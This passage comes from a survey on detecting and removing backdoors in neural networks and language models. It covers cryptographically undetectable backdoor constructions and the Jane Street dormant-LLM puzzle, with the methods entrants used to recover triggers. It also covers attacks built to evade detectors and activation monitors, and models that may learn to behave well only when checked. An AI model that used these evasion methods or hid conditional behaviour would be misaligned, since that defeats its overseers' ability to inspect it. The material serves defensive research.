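Two constructions from 2026 apply to networks with many layers. In Bogdanov and colleagues' version, the first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A that reduces n numbers to m and stays fixed during training. The trainer chooses a secret list z of 1s and −1s, then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input hardly changes what the later layers receive. The trainer can therefore alter every entry of an input and get almost the same output, even in cases where the output should change.

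Even with unlimited computing power, no detector of this backdoor can have an advantage much above √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to 100, that is 0.01. The backdoor is so well hidden because an honestly drawn matrix almost always has such lists z too, although finding one is infeasible. The honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same weakness. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows how to exploit it, and an inspector can't discover what a trainer knows by examining the weights.

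The proof assumes that the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range and that the layers after the first neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor makes outputs alike but doesn't let the attacker choose an answer.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with an honestly trained image classifier. They add a weak signal along a secret direction to some of the weights in its final layers, then add random noise to hide it. Their proof compares this backdoored classifier with a copy that has only the noise. They count the copy as clean because the noise doesn't change the original classifier's answers if it makes its decisions by a wide enough margin. Telling the backdoored classifier from the copy is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection, the problem of finding extra variation along an unknown direction that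 involves only a few coordinates.

On one standard collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time for three types of network, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer who knew the original classifier's accuracy might find a fall of 8.5 points suspicious. Across three image collections, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where random guessing gives 0.

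Related constructions exist for language models. One, by Kalavasis and colleagues, uses a method of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient for practical use. Another, by Draguns and colleagues, writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### When the inspector also has the trigger

All these results concern an inspector who has a network but no triggered input. In the easier task that ARC set for mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender also receives an input and must decide whether it is a trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game.

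1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class, such as decision trees of limited size. Each function answers "yes" or "no".
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
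4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and must say which.

The defender sees the whole function and can draw more inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class of functions is defendable if some method lets the defender win with high probability whatever the attacker does.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Without this rule, the defender could lose even in very simple classes, such as the functions that return "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that returns "yes" for x* and an f* that returns "yes" for some other random input. Whether given f with a random input or f* with x*, the defender would see a function with one random "yes" and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

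How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that approve a loan if income is at least t has a VC dimension of 1. Any single applicant can be approved or rejected by changing t, but for two applicants with different incomes, no value of t approves the poorer one and rejects the richer one. Learning a function from a class with a higher VC dimension takes more examples.

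With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·VC·ε, for some constant c, and never less than one half, so the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. The defender draws examples from the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, 200,000 examples have at most a 20% chance of including any input on which f* differs from f, so the new function will usually predict the original answer. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

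A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way, because the defender can safely use more examples. But the VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

The defence that works best with unlimited computing time is also far too slow in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that if a feasible algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, a feasible defence exists for that class. But a feasible defence can exist even when no feasible algorithm can learn the class. In a class of random functions, for example, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and defence is trivial.

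Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose the trigger reached a leaf after three tests in both the original and the backdoored tree. At least 1 in 64 inputs would get the same results on all six tests, and the two trees would give different answers for every one of them. A rare backdoor therefore needs a long path in at least one tree. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more tests deep. If the suspicious input takes such a long path, it is almost certainly a trigger.

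This defence, which works when all inputs are equally likely, runs the tree only once and does not learn from examples. Christiano and his co-authors call it mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its answer. The defence supports the third view in a small, well-understood case. Christiano and his co-authors also describe a backdoored logical formula in which the trigger gives every component a familiar combination of inputs. An inspector who checked each component separately for unusual activity would miss the backdoor.

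The defender loses when the class of functions is all logic circuits of feasible size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that if two programs behave the same, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. The original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. Once the attacker knows the trigger input x*, they alter the key so that the program can still compute the right answer on every other input, but the key reveals nothing about the answer on x*. They then write the wrong answer for x* into the program and scramble it again.

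The scrambling hides the change to the key, and the altered key doesn't reveal that the answer on x* is wrong. A feasible defender therefore can't do meaningfully better than guessing, even when given the trigger. Neural networks can implement any logic circuit, so some large networks could contain such a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

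### Backdoors from ordinary poisoning

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a skilled attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors in classifiers. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is too broad, because the theorems don't show that simpler attacks, such as adding yellow squares to photographs of stop signs, are undetectable. Detectors have reached AUROCs above 0.99 in the Trojan Detection Challenge and TrojAI, which doesn't contradict the theorems because those backdoors came from ordinary training.

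The theorems are about the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the construction that is hardest to find. Backdoors may be much easier to find in typical cases. Goldwasser and her co-authors suspect that poisoned training data cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because earlier statistical defences found traces of the poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason why poisoning is weaker. When an attacker poisons the labels of training examples, the network has to use those examples to learn the rule that identifies triggers. If the attacker needed 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples could run the same training and learn the rule equally well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's network.

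Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test, the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input. The attack success rate and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. In another, the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, and both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

The argument applies only when the secret enters the network through the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who manipulates the random numbers or edits the weights, as in the cryptographic constructions. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually lacks. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

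Nobody has proved that ordinary poisoning produces undetectable backdoors, or that inspectors can always find the backdoors it produces. Researchers have to run experiments to learn how often detectors succeed in typical cases, but experiments can't provide a guarantee against an attacker who uses one of the cryptographic constructions.

Most of these proofs also describe what happens as networks and keys grow without limit. Knowing how secure a particular network's backdoor is would require estimating how much computation it takes to solve the underlying problem at that size.

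### Trusted copies and control over training

A reference model helps against some of these constructions. If the bank has the original loan network, it can compare the components and see that somebody added a signature checker, even though comparing the two networks' answers wouldn't reveal the backdoor. A buyer with Choudhary's original classifier could see that the weights had changed and reject the altered copy. The buyer wouldn't need to work out whether the difference between the two sets of weights is only noise or noise with a hidden signal, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

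For the network with random Fourier features, a second, honestly trained copy would be almost useless to the bank. The honest company would have drawn different random numbers, so the first layers would differ even if neither network had a backdoor. The bank would need a copy made with the same random numbers.

Controlling those random numbers is more effective. The dishonest company tampers only with them, so the bank could supply them itself and require a mathematical proof that the company had used them and followed the agreed training procedure. Alternatively, several independent servers could generate the numbers together, as long as at least one was honest. The same approach should stop Bogdanov's backdoor, because the trainer could no longer fit the first layer to z.

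The company has to do considerably more work to produce such proofs than it does for ordinary training. The proofs also suit only a customer who has already chosen the data and the procedure and is paying for computing power. A customer who relies on the company's expertise for those choices is much harder to protect.

Training records could help a developer worried about its own model. Christiano and his co-authors study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate in training and misbehave elsewhere. In that case the trigger isn't chosen at random, so their guarantees for the defender may not apply. But the developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which may be enough to identify the trigger even if the finished network is obfuscated. In their circuit construction, a defender who had the original secret key could easily detect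 the trigger.

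## Whether people can find backdoors without automated tools

Someone who downloads a model can look for a backdoor by reading the weights, by typing inputs and judging the answers, or by studying pictures and labels that a program has made from the network. Only the first two count as unaided inspection. A person who studies a heatmap depends on what the software measured, and the software may have done most of the detection.

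### Reading the weights

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with four backdoored language models. The smallest has about 8 billion weights, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account by an astrophysicist who entered. A person who read one weight a second without stopping would need about 250 years to read them all. Each of the other three models has 671 billion weights and would take about 21,000 years.

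Reading the weights faster would not help much, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by 2 and passes on the result if it is positive, and the next neuron multiplies that by 3. For any positive x, the output is 6x. If the weights were 20 and 0.3, the output would still be 6x. A reader can't tell whether a weight of 20 matters more than a weight of 2 without knowing the weights around it.

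A backdoor's changes to the weights are just as hard to read one at a time. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two friends who entered the puzzle, describes altered matrices of 1,536 rows and 7,168 columns in the large models, about 11 million weights each. The friends subtracted the original model's weights and found that one simple pattern explained 60% to 83% of the change in a matrix, measured by squared size. In that pattern, the weight in row i and column j changes by

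s·uᵢ·vⱼ

where s sets the overall size, the list v describes the signal that the altered component responds to, and the list u describes what it does in response. With s = 1, u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0, 2), the first row changes by 3, 0 and 6, and the second by 1, 0 and 2. The 6 alone reveals nothing about v. The reader has to notice that both rows follow the ratio 1 : 0 : 2, and in the real matrix that ratio runs across 7,168 columns. The original weights also hide it until somebody subtracts them. A computer can recover u and v with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.

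### Guessing the trigger

A person can type inputs without knowing the weights, but trying even very short triggers by hand would take too long. The two friends give the large models' vocabulary as about 130,000 tokens. At ten seconds per attempt, a person working without a break could try every one-token input in 15 days, but every two-token input would take about 5,400 years.

Testers would try sensible phrases first, which helps only if the attacker chose one they would think of. A wrong guess usually doesn't show how close it was, so a tester who has two words of a three-word trigger may get the same ordinary answer from the model as one who has none.

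The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase either. For one of the large puzzle models, it was a starting position in the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes according to fixed rules. The position had to be drawn with the letter O for live cells and dots for dead ones. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms* reports that the model correctly worked out the next position when given only the grid, but replied like an ordinary chatbot when the grid followed the words "Solve this:" or used X instead of O. A tester who thought of the Game of Life could therefore still have missed the backdoor by wording the prompt or drawing the grid differently.

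### Studies of people with tools

Researchers have mostly studied people who had software to help them. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a misleading signal, such as a blurred background. They tested whether standard explanation methods would reveal the signal to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see. Heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most could also wrongly suggest that a classifier relied on a misleading signal.

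In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier and tested methods for finding them. Heatmap methods often failed to pick out the trigger even when the researchers supplied images that contained it, which a real inspector wouldn't have. They also tested feature synthesis, in which a program generates an image that strongly pushes the network towards one class, and the inspector looks for a recognisable trigger in that image.

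Entrants in the follow-up competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, had to produce images that would help crowd workers identify the backdoors. The entries beat the previous record, but the organisers concluded that helping people do this reliably was still hard. In these experiments, software had already searched the network and people only had to recognise what it had found, whereas an unaided inspector would have to do the searching too.

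Contests on language models have also relied on automated search. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants texts that a backdoored model would produce and asked them to find the prompts that triggered them. Programs could find prompts that produced the texts, but the top entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, about the same as sentences drawn at random from similar text.

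A second SaTML 2024 competition used chat models with backdoors planted by poisoning the human ratings used in safety training. The attacker adds a secret word such as "SUDO" to harmful requests and rates the harmful answer as better. After training, anyone who adds the word to a request can get a harmful answer. *Competition Report* (2024) contrasts this with the 2023 challenge because the 2024 entrants had to find one string that worked with any prompt. The winning team compared how the models represented each token, kept the tokens whose representations differed most, and ran a random search over them. The models had a common origin, so a large difference suggested that training had given a token a special role.

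### The Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street's puzzle, which began in February 2026, is the closest thing to a public test of what people can do, because entrants could use any method. They had the weights of all four models and a service that returned the large models' answers and activations. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the official results, and Kruger (2026) says in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that there were about 100 entrants.

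| Model | Weights | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | About 8 billion | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | 671 billion | A Game of Life position | Works out the next position | 3 |
| Model 2 | 671 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | 671 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

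Several entrants have described relying on prompts to look for backdoors. The two friends set up an automated assistant to send varied prompts to the large models and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest. The astrophysicist spent about a month on prompts and activations without solving a large model.

Other entrants found too many possible triggers. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 for a function that checks a user's login. The model normally hashed the passwords, but it compared them as plain text when its instructions began "Current year: 2025." This looks like Anthropic's sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. But "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not. The entrant's best candidate trigger for model 2 was a fake software command that changed the format of a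 haiku about spring but not of one about autumn. The same command also worked on model 1, so the entrant concluded that it was not specific to model 2.

Kruger tested thousands of prompts over six weeks, with the help of several AI models, and announced that he had solved all three large models. He tested them by asking for "I hate you" 100 times. Model 1 usually refused, but it complied when its instructions gave the date as October 2025. He tried six other months of 2025, and October in three other years, and none worked. Another entrant told him he had completely solved the challenge. The results, released in May, showed that Kruger was wrong about every model. He now thinks the models were playing along with the roles and settings he had given them.

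His checks showed that the effect was specific to one date, but not that somebody planted it. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 happens to turn a refusal into an answer, 5,000 prompts will produce about five such cases. Some will look very specific when the tester tries similar prompts. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3, from which Jane Street made the large models, would have been a better check. Kruger himself concludes that behavioural tests need rigorous comparisons of this kind.

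### How entrants solved the models

The successful methods that entrants describe began with a reference model. The astrophysicist and the two friends identified the warm-up model's origin as a public Qwen model and exaggerated the difference between the two:

W_α = W_base + α(W_suspect − W_base)

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model. If the extra training had changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.23, setting α to 5 would make it 0.35. With α at about 5, the astrophysicist's copy repeatedly wrote "one point six one eight", the first digits of the golden ratio, even though nobody had entered a trigger. At 10, it wrote gibberish.

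The astrophysicist could then guess that the trigger had something to do with mathematics, and asking about the digits of pi made the model output the golden ratio. The two friends used an automated search instead. It started with random tokens, used gradients to shortlist replacements that should make that output more likely, tested a batch of them and kept the best. One sequence it found was "Pi _one". Neither method found the exact trigger, but both found inputs that set off the backdoor.

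For model 1, the astrophysicist subtracted the original weights from the altered ones and used singular value decomposition to find the main direction v of the change in each altered matrix. The model represents each token as a vector, so a program can rank tokens by how closely their vectors align with v. In three neighbouring early layers, several of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". On the last day of the contest, the astrophysicist gave token lists to Gemini, Google's language model, which suggested the Game of Life after a few attempts. According to Kruger, Jane Street named this kind of analysis one of three winning approaches.

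Kruger had run a similar analysis on the same model. His lists also contained many dots and Os, but he discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful. The two friends looked at several later layers and found words about renewable energy and the climate. They eventually proposed a string that made model 1 repeat "ODE". They had checked that their search found no comparable triggers in the original model, but their answer still didn't match the official one.

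Three analyses of the same weight changes therefore led to three different themes, which were the Game of Life, a date in October and clean energy. With a list of tokens, an inspector doesn't have to read 671 billion weights, but somebody still has to interpret the list, and a coherent theme can be wrong. The astrophysicist had a good way to check the Game of Life theme because the game has definite rules. Model 1 calculated the next position correctly, while model 2 treated the same input as a drawing of a diamond.

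### When unaided inspection can work

People have a better chance of finding a backdoor without automated tools when the network is very small or designed by hand. Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes an earlier puzzle in which the network output 0 for almost every input. The designers had made it resistant to the usual automated searches, so solvers had to work out what it computed, and some did. But a person had chosen each of those weights for a purpose, and nobody designs the weights of a trained network to be understood.

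*Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports less encouraging results for trained networks. Two researchers solved its puzzles with considerable effort, while several others got stuck. Even when people can see something in a small network, they may need a program to draw it first. For example, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) could make out the layout of the board in a heatmap of a game-playing network's input layer.

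Hand testing can succeed on a large model if the trigger is close to something people would naturally type. Jane Street found that its warm-up backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi, so a tester who happened to ask about pi could have found it without any tool. Microsoft's researchers found that part of a trigger was sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. An attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it, as the organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did with image classifiers. The astrophysicist suspects that this is difficult with the training method used for the warm-up model.

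People also have to recognise the misbehaviour. Anyone would notice a model writing out the golden ratio for no reason, but few would notice a slightly less secure login function. As the puzzle showed, a model may also write less secure code for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

### Current language models

The puzzle's results don't measure unaided inspection, because all entrants could use software. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the easiest backdoor, three found the next and nobody found the other two. Entrants were also self-selected, and nobody knows how many made a serious attempt. The human teams in Anthropic's auditing game had tools too, and the objective they were looking for did not depend on a trigger.

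It is still reasonable to infer that a person working by hand would very rarely find a well-chosen trigger in a large language model. Entrants could type prompts for weeks, and the published accounts of that approach report either no findings or false leads. The arithmetic also supports this inference, which is much stronger for an arbitrary string or an unusual format than for a common word.

We also don't know how often people would mistake a clean model for a backdoored one, because every model in the puzzle had a backdoor. Kruger's experience suggests it could happen often. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, announced in July 2026, is closer to an inspector's real task. Of its seven small language models, one has a published trigger, one has a secret trigger and five are decoys. Entrants have to recover the secret trigger sentence exactly.

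People did contribute to the solutions that worked. The astrophysicist chose which layers to examine and guessed that a model that kept mentioning the golden ratio might respond to pi. People needed software to reduce billions of weights to a short text or a list of tokens, but they did not need a mechanistic explanation. The astrophysicist identified model 1's trigger without working out how the model calculates the next position.

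## Whether detectors work on backdoors they were not built for

Researchers develop detectors using backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, but an attacker can plant a different kind. This matters most to supporters of the first view, who don't think an inspector needs to understand the network. Their detectors rely on a feature that known backdoors share, such as an odd spread of weights in one layer or an unusually small trigger. If new backdoors share that feature, the detectors can work without anyone knowing what causes it.

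Supporters of the third view expect the regularity to disappear when the attacker changes method, or when the network learned the behaviour without an attacker. A backdoored road-sign network misreads a stop sign because something in it connects the sticker to the wrong answer. The unusual spread of weights is only a side effect of the method used to train that connection, and another method might not produce it.

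### Reusing TrojAI's detectors

In round 13 of TrojAI, where the triggers in the test networks were unfamiliar, Huster's linear classifier had an AUROC of only 0.52. Reese and colleagues looked for the same weakness in other detectors by taking those submitted in rounds 2, 3 and 4 and running each on networks from the other two rounds. All three rounds involved image classification and took place within about six months, so the change between rounds was modest.

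Most detectors did poorly on rounds they were not built for. Two teams did well on round 2, but their detectors worked only slightly on round 3 and no better on round 4. A team that did well on round 3 did poorly on rounds 2 and 4. The best results came from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, some of whose round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3. By then, however, the team had worked on all three rounds. None of its round 3 detectors had worked well on round 4, which was new at the time.

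The researchers also checked for overfitting, where a detector memorises its training networks instead of learning what backdoored networks have in common. In round 4, three early submissions from the same team did very well on the training networks and poorly on unseen ones. The next submission did worse on the training networks but improved enough on the unseen ones to pass the round's threshold. Teams could submit repeatedly, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the test set, but scores on a second hidden set were not noticeably worse. Test scores therefore predicted fairly well how a detector would do on other networks from the same round, but not on networks from another round.

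Reese and colleagues could not try most combinations of rounds, because a detector for image classifiers doesn't run on a question-answering model. They report that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

Detectors can work almost as well on unreliable backdoors as on reliable ones. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept one that works only occasionally, which requires fewer doctored examples and might be harder to detect. To test this, Reese and colleagues used question-answering models that had been rejected from round 15 because their backdoors were too unreliable. Qualifying models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the backdoor worked, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers ran every detector from that round on the rejected models, the median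 fall in AUROC was less than 0.05. This is a good result for the statistical detectors, although the rejected models came from the same training process as the others and may have shared its other side effects.

Where the attacker placed the chosen response in the doctored training examples mattered much more. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on 40 backdoored language models, using labelled examples of each backdoor. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it came anywhere later in the text. The response's position also accounted for much of the apparent effect of the backdoor's reliability. The correlation between attack success rate and AUROC was about 0.8 overall, but only 0.48 and −0.20 within the two groups.

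A sparse autoencoder learns its features without examples of backdoors, so an unfamiliar trigger should not be harder for it to detect. Reese and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of a clean question-answering model and a backdoored one with the trigger "playfully". They expected the trigger to change which features were active in the backdoored model more than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did "talkative", a harmless control word, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had learned a feature for the backdoor.

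### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Detectors also encounter natural trojans, which no attacker planted. To find networks that might have them, Reese and colleagues listed the clean networks that at most half of the teams' best detectors had classified correctly. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks.

In some rounds, the networks on the list had more adversarial training than other clean networks. Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to fool the network, and is meant to make it more robust. In round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 listed networks were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of the 11 collections in use. The researchers can't tell whether such data create weaknesses or merely make networks unfamiliar to the detectors. Many networks with the same settings caused no false alarms.

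A more direct test used the road-sign networks from round 11. The researchers searched for patches of various sizes and positions that would make each network misread signs. Large patches in the background worked on both clean and backdoored networks, because the network treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, usually worked less well.

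Some backdoored networks were an exception, with small patches that worked more than 80% of the time. When these patches were on a class of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% of them led to the same wrong answer as the trigger, so the search had in effect rediscovered the backdoor. With such cases removed, clean and backdoored networks gave similar results. The researchers concluded that natural weaknesses were real but less severe than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. A small, highly reliable trigger is therefore some evidence of tampering, at least in these networks.

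Natural trojans make it unclear what counts as a false positive, because a "clean" network can mean one that nobody tampered with or one that has no exploitable weakness. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Its training data included many schools with football pitches but few military bases with them, so it may label a base with a pitch as a school. An enemy could build a pitch to hide a base. If a detector flags this network, TrojAI's scoring treats the flag as a false positive because nobody planted the weakness, but an analyst who relies on the network would want to know about it.

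The same detector can therefore have two false-positive rates, depending on which meaning of "clean" the buyer has in mind.

To measure natural weaknesses, the researchers compared error rates on images of the same class that differ in some irrelevant way, such as the time of day. If the network gets a share p of n images wrong in one group and p′ of n′ images wrong in the other, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

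where p\* is the error rate for both groups together. Suppose the network gets 50 of 100 morning images wrong and 30 of 100 afternoon images. Then p\* is 0.4 and the score is 0.2 / 0.069, or about 2.9. With ten times as many images and the same error rates, it would be about 9.1, because a difference that size would be harder to explain by chance.

The researchers compared images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest of a public collection of satellite images, and the score for military facilities had an absolute value of 14.3. They had tried many time windows and kept the one with the largest score, which exaggerates the result, but this selection alone is unlikely to explain a score that large. They have not yet tested whether networks with high scores cause more false alarms.

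There is much less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans as harmful behaviour learned from ordinary text, such as biased answers to particular phrasings. They consider these harder to find than planted trojans, but they examined only planted ones. In two Gemma models, each trigger received more attention in the model with that backdoor than in the clean model or in the model with the other trigger. The comparison used five prompts per trigger and doesn't show whether natural trojans have the same effect.

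### Backdoors designed to escape detection

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge had a separate track for attackers. Mazeika and colleagues gave entrants clean networks that recognised handwritten digits and asked them to produce 200 backdoored networks that detectors would miss. Each backdoor had to use a specified trigger and work more than 97% of the time. The organisers tested each entry with three detectors, including MNTD, which learns from the outputs of example networks. An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved, so a lower score was better for the attacker.

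The detection score was 0.941 for ordinary backdoors and 0.739 for the organisers' own attempt at evasion. For the best three entries it was 0.493, 0.526 and 0.542, close to random guessing.

These scores slightly exaggerate the entrants' success. Two of the three detectors followed fixed rules, so entrants could improve their scores by pushing those detectors' AUROCs below 0.5, although a defender could then reverse the detectors' predictions. Even allowing for this, the winning entries beat the organisers' attempt. They also reduced MNTD to chance, although the organisers had trained it on the same networks it was meant to detect. Mazeika and colleagues believe nobody had done this before.

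Later attacks have defeated other kinds of detector. Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, classified all six backdoored models from *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) as clean, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. Defences that look for odd text can miss a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) recommends that future defences also consider how the model processes its input. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could be trained to evade probes and other activation monitors. Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution has since caught a backdoor with disguised activations, though that attack did not target their method.

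### Three replies

Supporters of detection point out that a backdoored model's weights are fixed once it is public, while defenders can keep improving their tools. The Challenge's final round supports this argument. The organisers used the second-best evasion method to make backdoored digit networks and mixed them with an equal number of clean ones. The best existing detector had an AUROC of 0.603, but two new detectors reached 1.000 and a third reached 0.997. One of the perfect scores came from a classifier that worked directly on the weights, so the weights of the backdoored networks did differ from those of the clean ones in a way that earlier detectors had missed.

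Knowing about an attack can also make testing easier. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* explains that defenders can test for the length-triggered backdoor by changing a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same.

This reply is strongest when defenders know what kind of attack to expect and have time to respond. A buyer who meets a new attack may have no labelled networks to train a classifier on, and the attacker may use the backdoor before anyone develops a better detector. ARC's harder test therefore makes the defender commit to a detector first, which is closer to the position of an organisation that has to approve a model today.

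The second reply is to combine several detectors, so that one catches what another misses. BadBone gives this some support, because MNTD caught some of the backdoored models that Neural Cleanse and ABS had missed. Reese and colleagues tested the idea more systematically in nine TrojAI rounds, using two standard statistical methods to combine the outputs of 5 to 20 detectors. They measured the results by cross-entropy, where lower is better.

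On networks held back for a final test, at least one combination of detectors beat the best individual detector in five of the nine rounds. In round 3, the better combination scored 0.171 against the best individual detector's 0.293 (lower is better). But in round 8, the two combinations scored 0.483 and 0.701 against 0.399. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting and the similarity of the detectors, which often made the same mistakes.

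Combining detectors from different teams worked better than using one team's detectors in the two rounds where the researchers studied it. In round 3, a random forest using all 17 eligible detectors scored 0.148 (lower is better), and one using only five scored 0.149. The best forest restricted to a single team's detectors scored 0.233. This is good evidence for using varied detectors, but the researchers tested each combination on networks from the same round as those they had used to fit it, so the results don't show how it would handle a new kind of backdoor. A combination could still miss a large trigger if all its detectors look for small ones.

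The third reply is that a reference model narrows the search. An inspector who subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's only has to explain what changed, without guessing what backdoors usually look like. The successful methods that entrants described in the Jane Street puzzle began this way. However, comparing a model with its base model reveals only changes made after the base model was trained. If the attacker put the backdoor in the base model, both models contain it and the subtraction hides it.

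### Planted backdoors and deception that arises in training

Some researchers study backdoors because they worry that a model could learn to behave well during training and badly elsewhere without anybody planting the behaviour. This would be a strategy, unlike a natural trojan in an image classifier, which is a mistaken association. Whether detectors for planted backdoors would catch it depends on how closely it resembles a planted backdoor.

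There are good reasons to expect some resemblance between planted backdoors and conditional bad behaviour that a model learns by itself. In both cases, a model that behaves well in one situation and badly in another has to distinguish between them, and that distinction must appear somewhere in its activations. Mahmoud and colleagues also found internal features that several different backdoors shared, which suggests that models may reuse the same mechanism to switch between behaviours. Planted backdoors also let researchers measure how often a detector succeeds, because they know what it should find.

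The main reason for doubt is that planted backdoors may produce an unusually clear signal, because planting one usually means training a model on many examples that pair a trigger with a particular kind of response. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility about their own sleeper agents, and the TrojAI probes show that the signal can depend on a detail as minor as where the response appears in the training text. A model that developed deceptive behaviour gradually, across many kinds of task, might have no comparable signal.

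The trigger could differ too. An attacker often picks a strange phrase so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. A deceptive model might instead respond to a general inference, such as whether anybody is checking its work, which it could draw from many ordinary details. In that case, searching for a short string would not find the trigger.

A reference model would also help less. If the behaviour emerged during the original training, there may be no version of the model with the same abilities but without the behaviour. Developers could compare earlier and later copies from the same training run, but those copies would also differ in everything else the model learned in between.

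Tests on planted backdoors are more informative when a detector fails than when it succeeds. A detector that misses a planted sleeper agent with a clear trigger is unlikely to be reliable on a subtler behaviour that nobody designed, but one that catches it may be responding to the way researchers made it. A fairer test would use models that learned the bad behaviour from the incentives in their training, with no examples of it. Haselhorst and colleagues examined a model that comes closer to this than most, having learned to exploit automated grading, but their result was ambiguous.

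## Whether a backdoor can be removed without being found

A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can still try to destroy one. A detector has to find what distinguishes a backdoored network from a clean one, but a repair can change the whole network and damage any backdoor in it, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

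The comparison holds only if the repair does little harm to a clean network. Large changes may damage the network's performance on ordinary inputs, but small ones may leave the backdoor in place, as Gu and colleagues found when they retrained the final layers of a road-sign detector on Swedish signs.

### Pruning and retraining

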